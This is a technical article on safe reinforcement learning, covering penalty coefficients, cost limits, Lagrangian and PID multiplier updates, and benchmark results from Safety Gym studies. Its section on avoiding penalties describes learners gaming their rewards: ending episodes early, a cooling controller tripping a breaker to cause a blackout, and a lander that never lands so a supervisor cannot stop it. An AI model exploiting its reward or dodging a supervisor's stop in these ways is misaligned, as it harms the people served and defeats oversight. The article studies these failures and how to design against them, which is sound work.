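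- **Removing patterns.** While the coefficient was small, its exact value made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance quickly collapsed, and the side effects fell to almost nothing soon afterwards. Safety improved only after performance had dropped, so at the settings in between the agents were bad at both.
- **Creating patterns.** Agents could earn a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. On a combined score, every agent in the sweep did worse than one that takes no actions.
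- **Navigation.** No coefficient produced safe behaviour. Larger ones tended to reduce the damage, but it was still substantial. The safe route went through a region of hardy yellow patterns that soon recover, and the other region held fragile green ones. No agent reliably learned to take the yellow route.

Like the agent on the island, the navigation agents seem to have lacked information about which places were dangerous, and a larger penalty couldn't provide it.

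The best penalty size differs from task to task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes learners that are penalized for proposing unsafe actions, which a safety filter then corrects. For a simulated quadrotor, only the larger penalty factors gave stable learning and fewer corrections. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, a low factor worked best.

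### When a rare penalty drowns out everything else

A very large penalty makes the average reward hard to estimate, even for a skilled system. Suppose a car earns 100 points per trip, loses 5 million in a crash, and crashes on one trip in 100,000. Its true average is about 50 points per trip. But about 90% of batches of 10,000 trips contain no crash and average 100, while a batch with one crash averages −400. No batch average is close to 50. The learner needs around 2.5 million trips to estimate the average to within about 10 points, and would need hundreds of millions to notice that a smoother way of braking earns one extra point per trip.

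*The Weakest Link* (2026) describes this problem in training one language model on the reasoning of another. If a single word or word fragment crosses the permitted boundary, the return of the whole text becomes the penalty value. The paper's method applies the penalty at the point where the text crosses the boundary, so the learner can calculate the average penalty over every possible next word instead of waiting until it happens to pick a bad one. This provably reduces the noise. A car can't do the same without a model that gives the probability of a crash after each action.

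The shape of a penalty can also lead designers to choose large coefficients. Some designers penalise only the cost above a limit, and square the excess so that the penalty rises smoothly. *CSPO* (2026) explains that such a penalty typically matches the original constraint exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. If each extra hot interval saves the cooling controller €3.75 and an excess of $x$ intervals costs $\rho x^2$, the best excess is $3.75/(2\rho)$. That is 1.9 hot intervals over the limit when $\rho = 1$ and 0.02 when $\rho = 100$. Bringing the excess close to zero therefore takes a very large coefficient, which the paper warns can make the learning updates noisier and the behaviour too cautious.

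Designers can sometimes scale down rewards and penalties without changing what the learner should do. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a language model whose prompt states a required accuracy $p$. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $p/(1-p)$, so answering has a positive expected reward exactly when the model's chance of being right is above $p$. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%, so questions with strict targets can dominate training. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by $1-p$ leaves the break-even point unchanged and keeps every penalty below 1.

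But the rescaling also weakens the signal. With full rescaling throughout training, the model behaved almost the same whatever the target. Without rescaling, it learned to distinguish the targets fairly early, but the share of questions it declined fluctuated sharply. So He and colleagues started with the original penalties and phased the rescaling in. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the resulting model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% specified in the prompt.

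GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group, so in most groups the size of the penalty has no effect. If nine answers out of ten are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets a training signal of −3 and each right one gets 0.33, whether the penalty is 1 or 99. A designer could raise the penalty a hundredfold and see hardly any change. Mohamadi and colleagues, whose penalties clearly did affect behaviour, left the division out, as did He and colleagues.

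### Avoiding the penalty but not the harm

A learner can also reduce its total penalty by ending the task early. Many simulated tasks end as soon as the system leaves a permitted region, for instance when a walking robot falls over. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) points out that if the rewards are negative, ending the episode early can look like a good solution. In its example, the controller is supposed to balance a pendulum upright, but the optimisation can settle on ending the episode to avoid further penalties.

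Raising a penalty that applies at every step strengthens the incentive to end the run early. Suppose a cooling controller loses 20 points for each hot interval and faces 30 more of them during a heatwave. If it could end the run by tripping the main breaker and causing a blackout, it would save 600 points. With a penalty of 2 per interval, it would save only 60. To remove the incentive, the designer has to make the penalty for ending the run larger than the total the controller could lose by continuing.

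A supervisor with an emergency stop can create a similar loophole. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander and a supervisor who stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to avoid the penalty by staying away from the ground. A real lander that never lands eventually runs out of fuel.

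How much an agent learns from a penalty for being stopped by a supervisor depends on when the supervisor steps in. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, the agent can avoid the penalty only by following that policy. But many policies avoid the penalty when the supervisor stops only one particular mistake, and most of them may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues therefore started from an existing policy and added a penalty for departing from it, and their agent learned to land.

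In theory, even a tiny weight on the existing policy is enough to pick a good solution from those that avoid every stop. But Pronovost and colleagues expected a very small weight to require much more data in practice, because the learner would have to detect very small differences in reward. The same problem arises when the task reward is tiny compared with the safety penalty.

Several moderate penalties can add up to one that is too large. In *RLNVR* (2025), a language model received separate penalties for echoing its prompt, repeating itself, lacking variety and giving empty replies. Together they outweighed the positive rewards, and the model began echoing its prompt despite the penalty, apparently because one small, predictable penalty was better than the risk of several.

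The developers restored the balance by cutting the penalties by 60–75%, and suggest that penalties should total no more than half of a typical positive reward. That limit may be sensible for faults of style, but for a car it would mean that driving is still worthwhile with two crashes for every safe arrival.

### Raising the penalty as the learner improves

People usually defend lenient driving rewards by arguing that a harsh penalty would teach the agent to stand still. Knox and colleagues recommend addressing this by starting with a good policy or by raising the penalty to its true value during training. They also point out that an agent still learning to drive is right to refuse under a harsh penalty, because its driving is not yet safe enough.

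The penalty that discourages crashes without making the car stay still depends on how well the car currently drives, so no fixed low penalty stays right for long. Knox and colleagues would therefore leave the true reward alone and lower the collision penalty early in training through a separate, temporary adjustment. Once that adjustment is removed, the best policy is again the one that is best under the true reward. In the puzzle experiment, a designer could follow this advice by continuing to train the model from the penalty-10 run with a penalty of 20.

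Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, tested gradual tightening with a cost budget. An attempt earns a reward only if it completes the task within the budget. Their method keeps the budget as close to its final value as possible while the learner still earns about half of the maximum reward, so the budget tightens only as fast as the learner improves.

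One analysis covers a maze in which the learner turns left or right $H$ times and only one of the $2^H$ routes is within the final budget. A learner that starts with the final budget gets no reward until it finds that route by chance, which takes $2^H$ attempts on average. If the budget starts loose and is tightened gradually, the number of attempts grows roughly as $H^3$. For a 95% guarantee, the formula gives about 2,750 attempts instead of 4,096 for 12 turns, and about 41,000 instead of a billion for 30 turns. The proof assumes that costs rise steadily from the leftmost route to the rightmost, so the learner is rewarded for the correct first turn even under a loose budget. If low-cost and high-cost routes were mixed together, starting with a loose budget would help the learner much less.

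Gradual tightening also worked better than a strict budget from the start in small grids where touching lava forfeited the reward. The researchers then trained a language model to solve arithmetic problems within a strict limit on answer length. It solved 74% of them within the limit after gradual tightening, and 61% after training under the final limit throughout. Long answers do no damage, though, so this result shows only that gradual tightening helps with learning.

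*Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a cost limit above the true one and lowers it in a straight line. It does this because early predictions of cost are inaccurate and can lead to excessive penalties, and because a learner that settles too soon in a safe region may never learn the task properly. In a live system, however, the looser early limit allows real harm. Suppose the cooling controller's limit starts at 20 hot intervals a day and falls to the true limit of five over 20 days. This schedule permits about 150 more hot intervals than a fixed limit of five would. A designer can avoid that harm by training the controller under the looser limits in a simulator and putting it in charge of the real building only once it can stay within the true limit.

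## Is a limit on harm easier to set than a penalty?

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The right fine depends on how much a trip earns, how well the car drives and how much risk people will accept. With a limit, the designer only has to choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

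### The case for a limit

A limit uses units that people outside the project understand. A regulator could check a limit of one crash per 500,000 km against a log of trips, but a collision penalty of 5 million or 45 million points means little to them.

A limit also doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. In the cooling example, the middling policy scores highest for any $\lambda$ between 3.75 and 13.3, so $\lambda = 5$ works. If every amount in the reward doubles because prices have risen, the range becomes 7.5 to 26.7. Now $\lambda = 5$ selects the aggressive policy, with 20 hot intervals a day, while a limit of five still selects the middling one. (An algorithm that searches for the multiplier can itself be sensitive to the reward's scale, and Achiam's thesis tests a way to remove that sensitivity.)

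An owner might object that if power costs twice as much, a few more hot intervals would be worth it. Unlike a limit, a penalty in euros adjusts for this automatically. That is a drawback of the limit only if the owner would accept more harm for a large enough saving.

Once a policy meets the limit, the constraint no longer affects it. Ray and colleagues consider this an advantage of constraints. With a limit of 25 hot intervals, all three cooling policies comply, so the multiplier is zero and the controller chooses the cheapest policy.

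Finding the penalty that produces a given level of harm can take many attempts. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a search that took seven full training runs to find the penalty coefficient that removes half of a neural network's parameters. The first two runs bracketed the target, and the other five narrowed the range. In a live building, each run could mean weeks of real hot intervals.

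They also argue that a limit makes designers more accountable. When a team lowers a penalty coefficient, it relaxes the safety requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning to everyone else. If the team instead raises a limit from five to eight, the change to the requirement is obvious, and anyone with the data can check whether the system meets the new limit.

### Every limit has a matching multiplier

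For a cost limit $d$ and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, define

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \left[ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d) \right].$$

This is the penalised problem plus a constant $\lambda d$, so the same policies are best. A policy within the limit loses nothing from the second term, so $D(\lambda)$ is never lower than the best return the limit allows. The difference between the smallest $D(\lambda)$ and that best return is called the *duality gap*.

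Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for a broad class of problems with continuous states and actions. For finite problems the result goes back to Altman's 1999 book. So for each limit there is a multiplier at which the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value. The 2019 theorem has these conditions:

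- Rewards and costs are bounded, and both use the same discount factor.
- Some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*).
- The learner may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random.

The proof works by mixing policies. A policy's return and cost depend only on the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a weighted average of theirs, so its return and cost are weighted averages too. The return-cost frontier, the curve of the best return at each level of cost, is therefore concave. At every point, a straight line can touch the curve from above, and the slope of that line is the multiplier.

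Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero, because no cost is below zero. The duality gap may still be zero, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Real learners use neural networks, which can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error. If rewards and costs are at most 1, the multiplier is 4, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total of 0.01, the loss is at most 5 on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. They concede that most networks in the literature are less flexible, since they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

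The result can also fail when designers don't trust their model of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a probability is known only to lie between two values and the policy must work in the worst case. The gap is positive unless the two values are equal.

### The right multiplier can still give the wrong policy

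Suppose a fast policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 1, a slow policy has a return of 6 and a cost of 0, and the limit on cost is 0.5. The best permitted option is to use each policy half the time, which gives an average return of 8 and an average cost of 0.5.

| λ | Score of fast (10 − λ) | Score of slow | Score of the equal mixture | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
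| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The lowest $D(\lambda)$ is 8, at $\lambda = 4$, which matches the theorem. But the penalised learner always picks the fast policy when $\lambda$ is below 4 and the slow one when it is above 4. At 4, every mixture of the two scores the same, including the one that is always fast, which breaks the limit. As with the risky action in Massiani and colleagues' example, no fixed $\lambda$ makes the best permitted policy score higher than all the others.

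*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains why this is common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but under a limit the best policy may need to. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so knowing his strategy doesn't help her choose her own. But if she plays anything other than an even mix, Bob can change his strategy and beat her.

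The problem also arises in monitoring tasks, where a robot has to divide its time between places. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in the region between them. It can do this by tossing a coin at every step. With fixed weights on the two requirements, the best policy either neglects them or stays in one region forever, except when both weights are exactly 1 and all policies score equally.

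Their solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot works, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time. If an operator stops the adjustment and keeps the latest policy, the robot may never visit one of the regions.

Another way to get the mixture is to pick one policy at random before each run and use it until the run ends. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) uses such *mixed policies*. In the cooling example, using the aggressive policy one day in 16 and the middling policy on the other days would bring the average to exactly five hot intervals and save €3.75 a day. Most owners would find that saving too small to bother with, but in the fast and slow example mixing raises the return by a third over the slow policy.

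But randomising can be hard to defend. The blog post mentions websites and self-driving cars, where someone may have to explain why the system treated two identical cases differently. If the operator rules out randomising, the frontier can have dents again. Suppose a fourth cooling policy has a return of −€445 and 10 hot intervals a day. With a limit of 12 and no mixing, it is the best choice, but no $\lambda$ selects it, because at every value either the middling or the aggressive policy scores higher.

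Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure in a problem with one variable. The aim is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0° and 90° while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The answer is 30°, but a penalty on $\sin x$ leads to 0° or 90°, even when its coefficient is the exact Lagrange multiplier. To check in advance whether a problem has such a dent, the designer would need to know the frontier near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

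### What should the limit apply to?

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven kinds of limit, and the choice can matter more than the number. Consider a steady controller with four hot intervals every day, and the erratic one from earlier, which has none on 59 days and leaves the servers hot for all 288 intervals of the sixtieth. With $C$ as a day's total cost:

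| What the designer limits | Formula | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | 4 | 4.8 |
| Chance of any violation | $\Pr(C > 0) \le \delta$ | 100% | 1.7% |
| Average over the worst 5% of days | $\mathbb{E}[C \mid \text{worst } 5\%] \le d$ | 4 | 96 |
| Cost on every day | $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$ | 4 | 288 |

Both controllers meet an average limit of five. A 2% limit on the chance of any violation is worse, because it allows the erratic controller and rules out the steady one. That kind of limit doesn't account for how bad a violation is, so it suits harms where a single violation is a disaster, such as hitting a pedestrian.

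It is also hard to solve for directly. Researchers often replace it with a limit on the average number of unsafe steps, since

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

If the average number of intervals in violation is at most 0.01 a day, the chance of any violation on a given day is at most 1%. Limiting the average can be far stricter than intended. If every overheating lasts an hour, or 12 intervals, the limit allows overheating on one day in 1,200 instead of one in 100.

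A limit on the worst cases catches the erratic controller, but needs a lot of data. The worst 1% of 100 days is a single day, and a fault that occurs once in ten years probably won't be in the records.

An average limit also allows more harm in dangerous periods if there is less in quiet ones. A limit of five hot intervals a day, averaged over a year, allows 1,825 in total. If the 300 mild days have none, the controller may have 28 on each of the other 65, when the servers are already under strain. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every starting state, but the blog post shows that a limit can make the best policy depend on how often each start occurs. In its example, a system that starts on the right does one unit of good. If it starts on the left, it can take an action that earns a reward and does one unit of harm, and on average the harm must not exceed the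 good. The best policy takes the harmful action in two thirds of the runs that start on the left if those are 60% of all runs, but in only one third if they are 75%.

A separate limit for every state, $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[c(s,a)] \le d$ for all $s$, would prevent this. But some states may have no action that meets the limit, for instance when a car is already skidding. Wachi and colleagues also describe limits that vary from step to step, which suit a car whose speed limit changes along the route.

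### Choosing the number and writing the cost

The designer still has to choose $d$. *Safety Gym* supplies a cost function for unsafe interactions but no limit, because Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the human designer. The best source for $d$ is an outside standard, such as a human crash rate or the server manufacturer's tolerance. Without one, the multiplier can help, because it gives the price of tightening the limit. If mixing is allowed, going from five hot intervals a day to four costs the building's owner €3.75 a day, and going from four to three costs €13.33. The owner might then decide that four is low enough, but this means comparing money with harm, which the limit was meant to avoid.

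A limit can also be impossible to meet. None of the three cooling policies gets down to 0.5 hot intervals a day, so a constrained problem with that limit has no solution, whereas solving a penalised problem would still produce a policy. With only one limit, the designer can check whether it can be met by minimising hot intervals alone and comparing the minimum with the limit.

Limits that can each be met alone may still conflict. A controller might keep the server room cool by constantly restarting the compressors, which would break the limit on restarts. Miryoosefi and colleagues' algorithm handles several requirements at once. In a grid world, the researchers limited route length and the chance of hitting a rock while also requiring wide coverage of the grid. If no policy meets every requirement, the algorithm looks for the policy with results closest to the permitted set in straight-line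 distance. With that measure, one extra hot interval counts as much as one extra restart, so the choice of units weights the requirements against each other, as a penalty coefficient would.

Ray and colleagues avoided such conflicts in their experiments by combining all kinds of unsafe contact into one cost. This also sets the relative weights of different harms, because each unsafe step counts as 1 whatever the robot hit.

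The cost function is probably the hardest part to set. The cooling controller's cost is zero at 31.9°C, 1 at 32.1°C and still 1 at 60°C. In driving simulators, the cost usually appears only at the moment of collision, so it gives no more warning than a collision penalty. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to provide a warning by using an image model to score how dangerous each scene looked, but they found no evidence that the scores rose before collisions.

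Their experiments also show how far a learner can exceed a clearly stated limit. They trained cars in simulated dense traffic using a standard method that adjusts its own multiplier, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per drive. In testing, 39.2% of drives exceeded 25 and 31.6% exceeded 100, so the average was above 33.

The version with the image model reduced the share of drives with a cost above 100 to 19.4%. But 28.6% of its drives had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the standard method, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that barely drove. On a separate racetrack, none of the policies completed a single stage of the route, and lower cost mostly meant less distance travelled.

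One remedy is to limit the harm per kilometre:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{crashes}] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{km driven}]}{500{,}000} \le 0.$$

A limit on harm per kilometre still fits the standard form, since each kilometre adds a small negative cost. A parked car also meets this limit, but a car can no longer make up for dangerous driving by driving less.

### Could one well-chosen reward do the job?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues reject the separation of rewards and costs. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and that the high limits in common use let constrained learners violate safety unacceptably often. They want designers to aim for one better reward that uses an estimated penalty, such as theirs, instead of a hand-picked one. They appeal to the *reward hypothesis*, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal can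 be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Ray and colleagues cite the same hypothesis in favour of constraints, arguing that if rewards can express any goal, then costs can express a vast range of restrictions.

The fast and slow policies are a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. A designer with a limit of 0.5 ranks a daily coin toss between the two policies above the slow policy and rules out the fast one. No reward function can produce this ranking, because the coin toss's expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns and so can't exceed both. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, a suitable reward exists if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. This ranking violates one of them, independence, which requires that if slow is better than fast, slow is also better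 than a coin toss between the two.

A defender of the single reward can reply that the ranking is the problem, since it is strange to call the fast policy acceptable on alternate days if it is too dangerous to use every day. This reply seems right for a risk of death, where each day's risk is equally bad, but wrong for compressor wear or emissions, where the yearly total matters and a quota makes sense.

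A single reward can also do more if the policy has a memory. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the current multipliers, which record how far the system has fallen behind on each requirement, to the state the policy observes. They can then train the policy with an ordinary algorithm and a reward that depends on the multipliers.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the more basic objection that a single reward can represent a goal only if all its outcomes can be compared and traded off against each other. Someone who believes no saving can make up for an injury doesn't have such a goal, although in a predictable system a large enough penalty can still produce the behaviour they want.

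Ramirez and colleagues apply their argument only to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that penalties may suit preferences better. By that test, the cooling controller can receive a penalty for each compressor restart, but the risk of burning out the servers needs a limit stricter than a limit on the daily average.

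## Can the system adjust its own penalty while it learns?

A limit spares the designer from choosing a penalty, but the algorithm still needs a multiplier to train with. Paternain and colleagues, who proved that a suitable multiplier exists, also warned that finding it can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. Most algorithms therefore start with a guess and correct it during training, using the cost they measure. (Nangue Tasse and colleagues' penalty also adjusts itself, but it uses value estimates and has no limit.)

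### The standard rule

Training proceeds in rounds. In round $k$, the learner runs its current policy $\pi_k$ for a while, measures the average cost, and then updates both the policy and the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr).$$

If the cost is above the limit $d$, $\lambda$ rises, and if it is below, $\lambda$ falls. The *step size* $\eta$ sets how far it moves. With a limit of 25, a step size of 0.035 and a starting value of 1, three rounds might go like this:

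| Round | λ during the round | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 35 | 2.225 |
| 2 | 2.225 | 40 | 15 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 20 | −5 | 2.575 |

The cost falls in every round, but $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost is below the limit. Going into round 4, the cost is already below the limit, yet the penalty is higher than it was when the cost was 40. If the cost stays at 20, $\lambda$ needs nine more rounds to get back to 1, and until then the learner may be giving up return for more safety than the limit requires. Once $\lambda$ is back at 1, the cost will probably rise again, since it was 60 the first time $\lambda$ was 1.

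The multiplier can also rise much faster than it falls. Because cost is never negative, $\lambda$ can drop by at most $25 \times 0.035 = 0.875$ per round. One round with a cost of 200 raises it by 6.1, which takes seven rounds at zero cost to undo.

The delay is worse for safety when costs are rising. Suppose the measured costs in three successive rounds are 15, 20 and 24. The rule lowers the penalty after each round because the cost is below the limit of 25, and raises it only after a round exceeds that limit. For the cooling controller, a round might be a week, so the servers would overheat too often for a week before the penalty began to rise.

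A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the multiplier $\lambda$ fluctuate more. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library of safe learning algorithms, warns that a large step size or starting value can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that proofs of convergence have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the learner may run many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

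### Violations that cancel out

The multiplier is a running total of how far the cost has been above or below the limit. In the example, if the cost stays at 20 from round 3 to round 12, $\lambda$ returns to 1. The average cost over the 12 rounds is then 25, which meets the limit, even though the first round's cost was more than twice the limit.

This cancellation is built into the usual guarantee. Each update adds at least $\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)$ to the multiplier, so after $K$ rounds

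$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta K}.$$

If $\lambda$ starts at 1 and never exceeds 10, the average excess after 1,750 rounds is at most 0.15. This bound still allows the cost to alternate between 5 and 45 throughout.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observe that the bounds then known for algorithms of this type all let strict compliance in one round offset a violation in another. Such bounds guarantee safety only for a mixture of all the policies from training. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the problem to oscillation, which keeps the individual policies from coming close to meeting the limit.

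A stricter total counts only the rounds above the limit:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

For the 12 rounds above, this total is 50, while the ordinary sum is zero. Müller and colleagues were the first to prove that an algorithm that updates the policy and the multiplier together can keep the stricter total growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and adds a regularising term to the problem. The average violation per round then shrinks towards zero, even when cautious rounds are not allowed to offset violations. Early rounds can still have large violations, and each round's cost is still only an average.

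### Borrowing from control engineering

Engineers call a rule that responds only to accumulated error *integral control*, and they have long known that it tends to swing back and forth. Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. Its cost and its multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle out of step. Their remedy was the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most widely used kinds in industry:

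$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\bigr).$$

- The *proportional* term uses the current excess, $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$. It raises the penalty at once when the cost is too high and drops away as soon as the cost comes down.
- The *integral* term uses the accumulated excess, $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$, as in the standard rule. Without it, the proportional term would be zero whenever the cost was exactly at the limit, so nothing would hold the cost there.
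- The *derivative* term uses the latest increase in cost, $\partial_k = \max(0, J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1}))$. It can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit, and it ignores decreases.

Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 0.05$ to the three-round example changes the multipliers from 2.225, 2.75 and 2.575 to 3.975, 3.5 and 2.325. The penalty now peaks after the worst round and starts falling while the cost is still above the limit. A derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost even reaches the limit. If the limit is 25, the accumulated excess is zero and the cost rises from 10 to 20, adding a derivative term with $K_D = 0.05$ brings $\lambda$ to 0.25.

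A simple imaginary learner shows the effect over a longer period. Its cost stays constant when $\lambda$ is 2. Each round, the cost falls by 10 for every unit of $\lambda$ above 2 and rises by 10 for every unit below. The cost starts at 40, and the accumulated part of $\lambda$ starts at 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with the standard rule | 40 | 35 | 17 | 10 | 22 | 41 |
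| Cost with a proportional term added | 40 | 27 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 26 |

With the standard rule, the cost returns to its starting value about every ten rounds, indefinitely. The proportional term makes it settle near 25.

Stooke and colleagues found much the same with real learners, which are noisier. On four *Safety Gym* tasks, adding a proportional term lowered the total violation over training for a wide range of $K_I$. They counted only the excess above the limit, so time spent below it did not offset violations. Raising $K_I$ far enough also removed the oscillations, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the return fell. The derivative term stopped the cost from overshooting the limit and slowed its approach, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

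The designer must now choose three settings instead of one step size, and all three have to scale with the reward, as the multiplier does. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's, so that $\lambda = 1$ always weights the two equally. With this change, learning was almost identical in a test with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their usual size.

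### How the rules compare over 2,480 runs

No method clearly won in the most thorough comparison so far, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026). The researchers used eight tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to *Safety Gym*. In four tasks a simple robot moves around hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot has to respect a speed limit. The researchers first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to measure the return-cost frontier. They then set two cost limits per task and compared three methods: a fixed multiplier based on those results, the standard rule with a step size of 0.035, and the PID rule. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds, for a total of $8 \times (25 + 3 \times 2) \times 10 = 2{,}480$ runs.

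Among the methods whose average cost was within the limit, the standard rule had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, the PID rule in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, the navigation task PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, no method met the limit on average.

| PointGoal1 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 |
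|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 23.8 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Standard rule | 22.8 | 25.5 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| PID rule | 24.7 | 30.8 | 22.3 | 27.5 |

Two of the methods missed the limit of 25 by half a point. The methods differed far more at the limit of 10. The standard rule met it, but its return fell from 22.8 to 6.6. The PID rule kept nearly all its return by incurring almost three times the permitted cost, so comparing returns alone would favor the method that broke the limit.

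The PID rule may have failed mostly because of its settings. Spoor and colleagues tested one configuration, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and the derivative term switched off. At an excess of 17, that $K_I$ adds 0.0017 to $\lambda$ per update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates in a run. By the published formulas, the standard rule adds the same amount in five updates. The fixed multiplier that met the limit of 10 was 4.67. Stooke and colleagues used proportional settings of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests, thousands of times larger than Spoor's. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against PID control in general, but good evidence that the new settings matter and that a common choice can be badly wrong.

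Results also varied widely across the ten runs behind each average. On PointCircle1, with a limit of 25, the standard rule's cost averaged 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether to train with a stricter limit than the real one, to leave a margin.

### Reading the slope of the frontier

How much return a margin gives up depends on the slope of the return-cost frontier, which is the return gained for each extra unit of permitted cost. On PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the standard rule's cost by 16 units and its return by 16 points, or about one point of return per unit of cost. A designer can tighten the limit with almost no loss of return where the frontier is flat, but should have a good reason for the exact limit where it is steep, because a small change in the limit, or a small error in meeting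 it, makes a large difference to the return.

The slope can change a lot within one task. Spoor and colleagues describe PointCircle1 as steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. But some of their runs had a return of 43 at a cost of 4, compared with 46 at a cost of 23, so the steep part may be confined to lower costs. For the one-legged Hopper, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. In theory, the frontier of the best possible policies can't become steeper as the limit loosens, so the last stretch probably reflects the policies the learner found rather than the best ones achievable.

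The slope also affects how informative a benchmark result is. A method tested only where the curve is flat can score well on return however badly it controls the cost. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both the flat and steep regions, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1. Their recommended limits do not include 25, the usual limit on these benchmarks, for any of the eight tasks.

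Measuring a frontier this way is practical only in a simulator. Each run used 35 million steps, which would take 333 years on the cooling controller at five minutes a step.

### Penalties that start before the limit

Several recent methods try to act before a violation instead of after it. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this by changing the shape of the penalty. If $x$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, their IP3O algorithm subtracts a fixed weight times

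$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

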